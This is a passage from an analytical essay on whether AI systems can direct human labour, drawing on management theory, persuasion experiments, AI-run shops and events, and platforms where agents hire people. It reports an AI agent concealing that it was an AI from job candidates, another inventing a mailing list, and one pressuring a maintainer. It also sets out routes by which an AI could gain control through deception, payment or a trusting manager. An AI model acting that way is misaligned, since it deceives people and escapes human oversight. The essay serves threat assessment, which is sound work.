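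If paying for results is risky, a manager might insist on a minimum standard instead. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. A participant acting as a worker decided how many points to give up, and the manager received two points for each. The manager could require a small minimum or leave the worker free to choose. Most workers gave less when the manager imposed the minimum, although a selfish worker would have given more, since he would otherwise give nothing. Most of those who reacted this way said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust or a limit on their freedom. The net effect on managers depended on the size of the minimum, since a higher one guarantees more.

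The experiment measured generosity in points rather than hours of tiring work, and people in many jobs expect rules and don't resent them. Still, it shows that a worker's effort can depend on what an instruction implies about the manager's opinion of her. Ana might work at 60 percent of her full pace because the manager checks on her every hour, and work at full pace if he stopped.

Leaders can also raise effort through the way they talk to workers. In a study published in 2022, John Antonakis and colleagues hired temporary workers to prepare letters for a charity's fundraising campaign. Some heard a standard speech about the job, and others heard a charismatic one with more stories, metaphors and similar techniques. Those who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17 percent more, an effect comparable to that of strong financial incentives in the same study. In later laboratory experiments,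 the benefit of charisma varied with the social setting. The 2022 study also covered only a single short job, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last if workers heard such speeches repeatedly.

A 17 percent gain is larger than the difference in output between many good and bad matchings. For Ana, Ben and Cy, choosing the best matching instead of the second best raises output by 11 percent if everyone works fully. Speeches might be especially useful to an AI system that can't pay workers, since it can produce them with almost no effort. Among the managers Weidmann and colleagues studied, too, skill at motivating people mattered more than the first matching.

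### Giving up output for the worker's sake

Ana's manager chooses the assignment with the lower total in the table because he expects it to produce more in practice. Another manager might accept a real loss of output because he cares whether Ana enjoys her work.

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how far people and AI models would sacrifice accuracy for a worker's enjoyment. They asked 800 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being managers who assign special projects to either a human worker or an AI system. For each project, participants saw how much more or less accurate the human was expected to be than the AI, from −35 to 35 points. They also saw how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each participant made 63 choices.

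According to the instructions, the accuracy figure already included any effect of enjoyment on effort. Participants therefore had no need to allow for reduced effort, and giving a human an enjoyable project despite lower accuracy made sense only for some other reason, most obviously to benefit the worker.

Collins and colleagues modelled the chance that a participant would choose the human as

P(human) = σ(β₀ + β_acc × accuracy difference + β_enj × enjoyment)

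where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, and the βs are weights estimated from the choices. Dividing β_acc by β_enj gives an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy. The first 200 participants, who didn't know how important the projects were, had a rate of 3.46. The other 600 saw a label saying whether each project was of low, medium or high importance to the organization.

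| Importance of the project | Points of enjoyment per point of accuracy | Accuracy that 100 points of enjoyment would offset |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.5 | 29 points |
| Low | 3.0 | 34 points |
| Medium | 4.0 | 25 points |
| High | 6.1 | 16 points |

Participants were more willing to give up accuracy to spare a worker an unpleasant project than to give a worker a pleasant one. In the group without labels, the exchange rates between accuracy and enjoyment were 3.0 and 4.1.

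The researchers gave 21 language models the same choices, 40 times each. With no label, the rates of 13 models differed significantly from people's, and eight of these gave enjoyment less weight, with rates from about 4 to 25. The labels also affected the models' choices more than people's. For low-importance projects, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, but for high-importance projects, 19 gave it less. In five models, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy for high-importance projects.

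The figure of 3.5 depends on how the researchers scaled enjoyment, and showing people only two numbers may encourage them to use both, so it shouldn't be taken as a general measure of how much people value happiness at work. The participants weren't running a real organization, and no worker had to do a project as a result, so the study measures what managers choose, not how hard anyone works. The comparison between people and models is more reliable, because both saw the same scales.

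These choices make an assignment score harder to interpret. Suppose a model puts Ana on task 1, for 18 units and a score of 90 percent. It may have made an error by taking the shortcut that was common in the Assignment Game, which leads to exactly this matching. It may instead have predicted that she would slack at task 2, or given her the task she prefers despite the lower output, and neither of those is an error.

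A tester can separate these explanations by keeping the table fixed and changing what the model knows. If the model moves Ana only after learning that she dislikes task 2, it isn't taking a shortcut. If it still moves her when told that her effort won't change, it also isn't doing so because it expects her to work less hard. The tester should also state how important the work is, because many of the models Collins and colleagues tested would probably get lower assignment scores on work described as unimportant, and a developer could mistake that for a lack of ability.

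## When workers may refuse: authority, consent and bargaining

If Ana doesn't want to do task 2, she could slack off quietly or tell the manager openly that she won't do it. An assignment test doesn't allow for her refusal.

Suppose three managers each choose the best matching, with Ana on task 2, Ben on task 1 and Cy on task 3. In each case Ana refuses.

| What the manager does next | Team output | Score of the manager's plan |
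|---|---|---|
| Insists, and Ana leaves | 14 at most | 100% |
| Gives way and swaps Ana with Ben | 18 | 100% |
| Wins Ana over | 20, minus the cost of persuading her | 100% |

If Ana leaves, the other two do best with Ben on task 1 and Cy on task 2, and nobody does task 3. The manager who lost her gets 70 percent of the possible output, but he scores the same as the manager who persuaded her to stay, because the test ends once the plan is made.

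Insisting isn't always a mistake. If *p* is the chance that Ana gives in when the manager insists, the average output from insisting is

20*p* + 14(1 − *p*)

This is more than 18 if *p* is above 2/3, so a manager whom Ana nearly always obeys should hold firm. A manager whom she obeys half the time would average 17 units by holding firm, and should make the swap instead. The right decision depends on how much authority the manager has over Ana, which the table does not measure.

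A tester could allow for refusals by deleting Ana's figure for task 2. The best remaining matching produces 18 units, so the manager who accepts her refusal would score 100 percent. That works if Ana would refuse task 2 no matter who asked. But she may refuse one manager and agree when another asks, and then deleting the figure would keep that difference between the managers out of their scores.

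### Bargaining with Ana

As with slacking, the manager can afford to pay Ana up to 2 units a day to do task 2. Suppose she would give up 1 unit of pay to do task 1 instead. Any payment between 1 and 2 units leaves both of them better off, and if they split the gain equally, she gets 1.5. If she would give up 3 units, she would want more than the manager can afford, and he should let her do task 1. He doesn't know how strongly she prefers task 1, and she has a reason to exaggerate.

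She could ask for more by threatening to quit. The team would produce 20 units with her and 14 without her, so she could demand up to 6. The threat is believable only if she has somewhere else to go, and it is weak if the manager can quickly hire an equally good replacement. If Ben and Cy made the same threat and all three succeeded, the manager would keep only 4 units, as under the pay scheme that kept reports honest. If the workers jointly refused to work, the team would produce nothing, so they could bargain over all 20 units.

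Paying Ana can also cost more than her own bonus. Ben may see that complaining earned her 1.5 units and claim to dislike task 1. If the manager then pays all three workers the same bonus, he spends 4.5 units to gain 2. Persuasion avoids this problem because it involves no bonus that the other workers could ask for too.

How much a refusal matters therefore depends heavily on whether the leader can replace the person who refuses. An AI system that could contact thousands of strangers might fill every role even if most of them refused. It would be in a weaker position if the work needed a rare skill or someone it could trust with a secret.

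### Authority as something followers grant

Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, gave the best-known account of authority as acceptance in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. He held that people accept an order when they understand it, believe it fits the organization's purpose, find it compatible with their own interests, and can carry it out. An assignment test checks only the last condition, using the figure for what the worker can produce.

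Nobody weighs up every instruction this way. Barnard wrote of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a person follows without questioning them. Ana may not care whether she starts at eight or at nine, so she does as the manager says. The zone is wider for people who gain much more from belonging to the organization than they give up. Barnard also advised executives not to give orders that people won't obey, since open disobedience damages authority. If the manager insists and loses Ana, Ben and Cy may therefore be harder to lead the next day, and the figure of 14 units doesn't include that loss.

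*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) models why a worker would agree in advance to take orders. It compares two contracts. In a sales contract, the parties settle at the outset exactly what the worker will do. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within agreed limits.

An example with invented numbers shows when each is better. An employer has two jobs, packing and driving. Each morning one job turns out to be urgent and is worth 10 units to her, while the other is worth 4. Each job is equally likely to be urgent. Packing costs the worker 2 units of effort and driving costs 3.

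- If the contract specifies packing, the work is worth 7 units on average. After subtracting the worker's effort, there are 5 units for the two of them to share.
- If the employer can choose each morning, the work is always worth 10 units and the effort averages 2.5. That leaves 7.5 units to share.

The employment contract is better because the employer values flexibility and the worker barely cares which job she does. But if driving cost her 9 units, the employment contract would leave only 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 units. The employer would still order her to drive whenever driving was urgent, because the wage is fixed and she bears the effort. A sensible worker would then agree to pack but not to drive. The two arrangements break even when driving costs her 8 units.

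Simon used the term "area of acceptance" for the set of tasks that a worker agrees to do on request. An assignment test assumes that every worker's area includes every task in the table. If Ana's contract excludes task 2, a manager who assigns it to her has misread their agreement, even if his arithmetic is correct.

Simon's model gives Ana a reason to sign such a contract, but less of a reason to keep to it when she would rather not. Chaserant (2010), in *L’autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail*, argues that in financial terms the model describes a short-term contract combined with a call option on the worker's tasks, that is, a right to demand them later on terms fixed now. Chaserant concludes that this is not what lawyers mean by an employment relationship. The distinction matters for a leader who has no court or personnel department to enforce the contract, because an option is worth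 little if the other side can ignore it.

Barnard's theory has a different weakness. *Incorporating the contrary*, a critique of his sociology, argues that he set up his concepts to justify the dominance of formal organizations. A reader can accept part of this criticism without dismissing the theory. If Ana does task 2 because she can't pay her rent without the job, Barnard would count her as having accepted the order, and she has, but calling it consent hides the pressure she is under.

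### Telling legitimacy from pay and fear

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that legitimate rule, in which people regard the ruler's commands as rightful, can rest on law, tradition or charisma. Under legal rule, people obey whoever holds an office under rules they accept. Under traditional rule, they obey because things have always been done that way. Under charismatic rule, they obey out of devotion to a person they believe has extraordinary qualities. This is a stronger kind of charisma than skill at giving speeches, since it exists only as long as the followers believe in it.

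Most leaders rely on a mixture of these kinds of authority. A committee may have appointed the food bank coordinator, but she may also have drawn up the rota for ten years and earned the volunteers' admiration. If the committee replaced her with a computer program, the program might have the authority that comes with the post, but it would lack the authority she built up over those ten years, and the volunteers might not admire it.

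An observer who sees Ana at task 2 can't tell which of these reasons brought her there, or whether she is only there for the bonus. Changing one condition at a time would help. If she goes back to task 1 when the bonus ends, she was complying for the money. If she goes back whenever the supervisor leaves the room, she was probably afraid of punishment. If she stays at task 2 with no bonus and no supervisor, legitimacy is a good explanation, although she may also have got used to the task or come to like it.

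Some of these motives cost a leader more to use than others. If Ana dislikes task 2 by one unit a day, the manager has to pay her at least that much every day to do it. A fine of 3 units would also be enough if she expected to get caught half the time, because the expected penalty would be 1.5 units, but someone has to monitor her and she may quit. If she thinks the manager is entitled to give the order, another day of compliance costs him almost nothing. A leader without legitimacy therefore needs money or force, and more of it as the group grows.

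### Leaders whom the group chose

In *Legitimacy, communication and leadership in the turnaround game*, Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2015) varied leaders' legitimacy by changing how the leaders got the job. The leaders' groups had to move together from a poor outcome to a better one.

Such groups get stuck because each member's effort is wasted unless the others also work. Suppose there are four workers, each of whom can work 40 hours or not at all. A worker loses 5 points for each hour she works, and everyone earns 6 points for each hour put in by whoever works least. If all four work, each gains 240 − 200 = 40 points. If anyone stays idle, each person who works loses 200 points. Working is therefore worth the risk only if a worker thinks there's more than a 5/6 chance that all three colleagues will work too. If the colleagues decide independently, she has to be about 94 percent sure of each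 one.

Raising the bonus to 10 points per hour lowers the required chance to one half, or about 79 percent for each colleague. The workers still have to expect full effort from one another. A leader can influence those expectations directly, for instance by telling everyone at once to start at full effort next week.

Brandts and colleagues compared higher incentives with messages from leaders, and leaders elected by their followers with leaders picked at random. All of these interventions moved groups towards better outcomes, but messages had a larger effect than higher incentives. Elected leaders improved results significantly more than randomly chosen ones. Groups with both an elected leader and higher incentives almost always reached full efficiency.

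The result suggests that people listen more to a leader they chose, and Brandts and colleagues interpret it as evidence that selection affects legitimacy. But they also found that elected leaders did better because they sent more messages relevant to the group's performance. Voters may have picked people who were good at explaining the problem, or the election may have encouraged the winners to speak up. In either case, a randomly chosen leader who sent the same messages might have done as well.

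A cleaner test would give all followers the same messages, but tell some that an elected leader sent them and others that an imposed leader did. This would be easy with an AI system as the leader, since it can send exactly the same text to every group. If the label made no difference, a system that wrote good messages would not need to be elected, but a large difference would mean that writing well was not enough.

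Even a clear effect of elections would not tell us what Ana would do. In a turnaround everybody gains if the group succeeds, so followers have to trust one another but don't have to give anything up. Ana would have to give up the task she prefers for the benefit of the team, and a leader who can get people to do what they all want may still be unable to get her to do that.

### Orders from software

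An AI system can manage people only if they accept its instructions. Warehouses are a good place to study this because software there already assigns workers their next task.

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where workers collected products from shelves according to lists. The researchers randomly chose half of the workers to get their lists from a machine, while the other half got them from a person. According to the Olin Blog of Washington University's business school, the person was secretly following the same algorithm as the machine. The data covered 4,486 lists. Because the same algorithm assigned both groups' work, the experiment isolates the effect of who appears to give the instructions.

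Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process as fairer, by about one standard deviation. They were also 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficient, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. Bai attributes the gain to perceived fairness. People may suspect a human distributor of giving the easy lists to friends, even when he is only reading them off a screen. The effect lasted beyond the workers' first day in the experiment and appeared again with different warehouse workers, so novelty probably doesn't explain it.

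Both groups would get the same score on the assignment test because they had the same assignments, even though one produced about a sixth more.

These workers had agreed to collect products, so every list fell within Simon's area of acceptance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will accept any instruction from software. The work was also routine and the lists were similar, which gives people little reason to want a sympathetic boss who knows their circumstances. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that the gain may be limited to certain types of workers.

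Workers sometimes override algorithmic instructions. Another study at Alibaba, *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, looked at software that tells packers which box to use and how to fill it. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, often by taking a larger box. The researchers distinguished between packers who had information the software lacked and packers who found the instructions too complicated to follow exactly.

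They then trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized trial, packers switched boxes for 23.8 percent of these packages, compared with 29.5 percent under the old algorithm, and packing took 4.5 percent less time. The Olin Blog estimates that this could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. The new algorithm's plans would score worse than the old one's if judged without packers, because they use larger boxes than necessary, but they work better in practice because packers follow them more often.

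The same approach would help Ana's manager. If he can predict that she will refuse task 2, he can choose the 18-unit matching at the start and avoid a quarrel. But he would give up the 2 units he could have gained by persuading her. Software that learns only to avoid refusals will never learn which ones it could have overcome.

### AI managers that rate and pay people

Handing out lists is a small part of management, and people might resent criticism that costs them money more. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) tested such criticism in a workplace built in the video game Minecraft, where 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The researchers could record in detail what people did. Participants had a realistic idea of how good they were, so they could tell whether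 a rating seemed too low.

The AI manager followed evaluation principles that people had defined, but it rated workers lower than the human managers did, which reduced wages by 40 percent. The workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. According to the researchers, people reacted less emotionally to a poor rating from an AI than to one from a human. They warn that this could make workers easier to exploit, because they would resist less.

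This is hard to reconcile with Barnard's account, in which lower rewards should make people less willing to follow orders. One possibility is that people judge a boss's intentions as well as the pay. A low rating from a person can feel like an insult, while the same rating from software may seem to have no intention behind it. Another possibility is that losing 40 percent of the pay for a short experiment is too little to get angry about. Someone who had lost 40 percent of a salary might look for another job, whether a person or software had done the rating.

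Other studies disagree about how people react to AI management. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* reviews some in which workers missed respectful or empathetic evaluation, and others in which productivity rose because workers valued consistency and impartiality. People who expect a human manager to be biased against them are more likely to react the second way. The paper attributes the conflicting results partly to laboratory set-ups that fail to reproduce real management. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) also warns of hidden drawbacks when an algorithm assesses people's work.

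These findings are easier to reconcile if people care about different things in different jobs. Software has an advantage when workers mainly worry about favouritism, because it has no personal ties to them, but a disadvantage when they want somebody to understand why last week went badly. If Ana objects to task 2 because she thinks the manager gave Ben the better task out of liking for him, she might accept the same matching from software. If she simply dislikes the work, the source of the order probably won't matter much.

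The workers in these experiments seem to have been obeying the company or the researchers, since the software had no authority of its own. Alibaba employed the warehouse workers, and the researchers gave the AI manager its role in Minecraft. Both systems got their authority from an institution, but so did the managers whom Weidmann and colleagues studied. None of the experiments tested whether strangers would take orders from an AI system that nobody had put in charge.

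But software may not need standing of its own if it can influence somebody who has it. *Formal and Real Authority* distinguishes the right to make a decision from effective control over it. In its model, a boss who knows little about the available projects does best to approve her subordinate's proposal without checking it, so the subordinate in effect decides. A busy manager who approves every rota an AI system suggests is in much the same position. The system determines who does what, and the workers comply because she is their manager.

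This is also the best case for thinking that assignment skill matters to authority. A manager who has seen a system produce 50 good rotas in a row has a reason to stop checking them. A system with a high assignment score could therefore gain control over people's work without persuading any workers. Its control would still be limited, because the manager can take back the decision and workers who would refuse a plan from her will also refuse one from the system.

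### Strong authority with poor matching

The reverse combination, a leader with great authority who matches people badly to tasks, matters for an inability argument. If such leaders can do serious harm, a low assignment score is not very reassuring.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied its organization in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly by interviewing former leaders in prison. The founder, Shoko Asahara, claimed to be the only member who had reached full enlightenment. He gave his followers spiritual ranks, and even the highest was at least two steps below his own. Senior followers won his trust by showing they were willing to undergo harsh religious training. Most eventually received titles as ministers in a structure that imitated a government.

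Much of this fits Weber's charismatic rule, since followers believed that Asahara had extraordinary powers. But fear was also involved. Danzig and colleagues describe how the leadership easily drew in other senior members as it turned to violence, and isolated and killed people who objected. When it moved on to chemical and biological weapons, nobody openly resisted. We can't tell from their silence how many members believed in the plan and how many were too frightened to speak.

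The hierarchy made it easy to start the weapons programmes and supply them with resources. It also distorted the programmes by giving power and resources to people who were poorly placed to judge the work. A small group of leaders did most of the work themselves, which preserved secrecy but cut the programmes off from skills elsewhere in the organization.

Some appointments matched people's experience. The construction minister, for example, had worked for a large civil engineering company. But devotion and closeness to the founder, Asahara, also mattered a great deal. The five people in the highest rank below him included his wife, his mistress and one of his daughters. A manager who filled important posts on that basis would probably do badly on an assignment test.

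A defender of the test could plausibly reply that Aum Shinrikyo would have done even more harm with better matching. This suggests that assignment skill affects how much damage a group can do, but not that a group needs good matching to do serious damage, because 13 people died anyway. This one case refutes the claim that every dangerous organizer must be good at matching, but it can't show how common the exceptions are. Researchers study Aum Shinrikyo because it killed people, while groups that fell apart for lack of competent staff attract less attention.

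Some apparent poor matching may also have resulted from secrecy. Suppose the manager of Ana, Ben and Cy is planning something illegal and leaves Cy out because he thinks Cy would talk. Ana and Ben can then produce at most 15 units. If the manager gets all 15, he has done as well as he can with the people he trusts, but a tester who compares this with the maximum for all three workers would give him 75 percent. To tell a cautious organizer from an incompetent one, the tester would need to know whom the organizer could trust.

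## Measuring directly whether AI systems can persuade and direct people

Asahara was dangerous even though he filled important posts badly. Testing whether an AI system has power over people therefore requires checking whether they do what it asks. At the food bank, a coordinator might convince a stranger that the charity deserves support, get him to give £5 today, or have him drive the van every Saturday until Christmas. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. The stranger may be convinced and still give nothing, or give £5 and then forget about the food bank.

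Researchers have run good experiments on whether AI systems can change people's opinions or get them to take a single small action. The evidence on whether AI systems can get people to do sustained work comes from a handful of AI-run shops, events and online marketplaces, with no human-run versions for comparison.

### Changing opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. A persuader's effect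 is how much higher the final ratings were than the control group's, after adjusting for initial ratings.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did about 1 point better afterwards, which could easily be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

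The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

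The experiment may have held the humans back by not letting them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They might also do better in speech, or with people who already know and trust them. But the experiment shows that AI can beat trained people at changing strangers' opinions in writing.

Most of the change didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A leader who needs people to stay convinced for a year would have to keep talking to them, but Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs study.

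### Getting people to act

In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether conversations could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

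Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either kind of conversation.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

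The first experiment also included a small test of effort, which let participants click up to 100 times to raise money for the organization behind the petition. Those who had talked to the AI about the petition clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one of the eight petitions. Clicking repeatedly is dull, which makes it more like work than signing a petition is, but it still takes only a minute or two.

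Persuading people to agree and persuading them to act seem to require different methods. Supplying facts was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the methods. Across conditions, effects on support and signing correlated at only 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These correlations are very imprecise because the experiments had only 15 and 8 conditions. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate link is still possible.

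Testing a model's persuasive power by measuring opinions has a similar problem to relying on an assignment score. In both cases, the model's score may not predict what people will do. Measuring signatures or donations would be better, but neither shows whether people would keep turning up every week.

| | Changed opinion | Single act | Sustained work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with debaters and canvassers | Measured, then measured again months later | Donation of up to £1, with a new offer months later | Not measured |
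| Petition experiments | Measured straight after the conversation | Signature, donation, up to 100 clicks | Not measured |

In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who did. Someone recruiting for a cause might therefore do better to look for sympathizers than to convert opponents.

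### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has put AI agents (models that act through software over many steps) in charge of real businesses with human staff. It signed a three-year lease for a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna the goal of making a profit there. Luna's budget was $100,000, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay and legal protection, according to Fortune (2026).

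The agent could recruit because somebody had supplied the premises, the money and a legal employer. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's own post, reports that Luna didn't tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Once the shop was running, Luna made mistakes with the staff's schedules and placed large orders for things the shop didn't need.

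The company then opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, turned down candidates without enough experience of speciality coffee, and hired two baristas, whom it supervises over Slack. The baristas make and serve the coffee, and AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the agent oversees almost everything else.

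The baristas' knowledge has been important. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account by Andon Labs in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf labelled the "Hall of Shame", where customers can see them.

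By May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of an original budget of over $21,000, according to the Durango Herald. Much of the spending was on one-time costs, so a month of accounts doesn't show whether the café can make money, although the headline in PYMNTS suggests success.

These shops are the best evidence that an AI agent can direct people in ongoing work. The baristas kept working for a manager whose decisions they openly mocked, so staff don't have to admire an AI manager to do their jobs. But they had ordinary jobs backed by a human company, so the shops don't show whether an agent could direct people without a company's authority and payroll.

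### Events with AI organizers

No contract obliges guests to attend a free event, so an agent that organises one has to attract them in some other way. AI Digest runs the AI Village, in which several AI agents share a chat room and work towards a goal while the public watches. In 2025 it told four agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (AI Digest, 2025) reports that the agents worked for 33 days and about 25 people came.

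People had to step in to help the agents several times. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that by day 20 the staff had to tell them to stop looking for a venue and choose a park. One agent, OpenAI's o3, then made up a mailing list of 93 people. All four agents spent four days trying to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

Larissa Schiavo, who helped on the day, gives a first-hand account in *PRIMARY HOPE* and reproduces her emails with the agents. The day before, she asked them for her instructions and told them when she would arrive. She went to Dolores Park without a confirmation, carrying a laptop and a satellite internet connection. She received the slides with the story at 6:08 p.m., 22 minutes before she was due there, and their QR code didn't work. The event went ahead partly because she turned up without being properly asked.

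A second attempt, in June 2026, had newer models and more help. AI Digest gave the agents a week of help from Schiavo, an experienced event organizer, and $1,000 for her to spend at their request. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) includes a detailed summary, which is AI-written and carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The agents planned the programme, built the interactive displays and prepared the printed material. Schiavo offered them two venues, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping, tested the equipment and hosted the evening.

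More than 70 people said they would come, some of them after AI Digest promoted the event in its newsletter, but only 15 came. The guests were enthusiastic and submitted 13 pieces to a display wall. The agents had more trouble with the live parts. One took 69 seconds to deliver its opening line, and another missed its turn twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents each confidently identified it as something different. Another agent, Claude Fable 5, had done much of the preparation but missed the evening because Anthropic had suspended access to it under a US export control directive.

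The second event took about a week to prepare, down from a month, which suggests that the agents had improved, although Schiavo's help and the budget may explain much of the difference. Each year, the agents got people to attend one public gathering, where nobody had to come back the following week or rely on other guests to do their share.

### Marketplaces where agents hire people

An agent that can pay people may not need to persuade them. RentAHuman is an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people for tasks such as deliveries and photographs. Its founders, the software engineer Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched it on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that by July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, and that the agents usually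 work for a company or a developer.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software instead of the ordinary website. People can use those channels too, but some of the posting looked automatic. One account published 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system asked workers to telephone organizations, such as a public library, and send the answers to an address where a program could collect them.

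Half of the listings offered $25 or less per worker. The tasks included photographing a glacier and delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't establish how much humans had directed such requests, and a listing doesn't show that anyone did the job. Requesters had filled fewer than 3 percent of the 12,049 places, despite tens of thousands of applications.

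A later count had similar results. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) studied 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The platforms labelled 72 of these as posted by an agent or bot, under a total of 20 names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 listings. Almost half of the 779 listings involved a physical-world task, and 31 percent asked for evidence of the worker's identity.

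Workers can't be nearly as sure who is hiring them. In February the platform labelled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including every one submitted through a software channel.

Workers can't be sure of being paid either. One of the two researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, did so and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter apparently had a similar experience and earned nothing. An employer doesn't need legitimacy to hire someone for an errand, but workers have to believe they will be paid, and they may stop applying if they seldom are.

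### Getting people to act without authority

The previous sections described motivation and legitimacy as things a leader needs and an assignment test omits. On the marketplaces, a requester can direct workers without legitimacy and motivate them with pay. A courier who will never hear from the requester again doesn't have to regard the requester as entitled to give orders, and $25 may be enough motivation for an afternoon. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent with access to such a platform gains its workers' physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and meeting people.

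Paying people can substitute for having authority over them, and it costs least when the job is short. At $25 each, 100 errands cost $2,500, while a business with two full-time employees has to pay them every week. A lack of legitimacy therefore matters more the longer a project lasts.

Deception can replace consent in a similar way. A worker who telephones a library to check its opening hours has agreed to make the call, but not to whatever the requester does with the answer. Not all of the candidates who applied for Luna's shop job knew what would manage them. In the persuasion experiments, participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. People can also be asked for a favour without payment or deception, as the petition signers were, but they can refuse. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that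 an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused its request.

An AI system could therefore be a poor leader and still get people to do harmful things. But it couldn't easily use these means to build a group that understands a shared plan and keeps working on it.

### Whether serious harm needs willing people

A defender of the leadership requirement could reply that people fear large, lasting or openly harmful projects rather than errands, and that such projects still need people who know what they are contributing to and agree to it.

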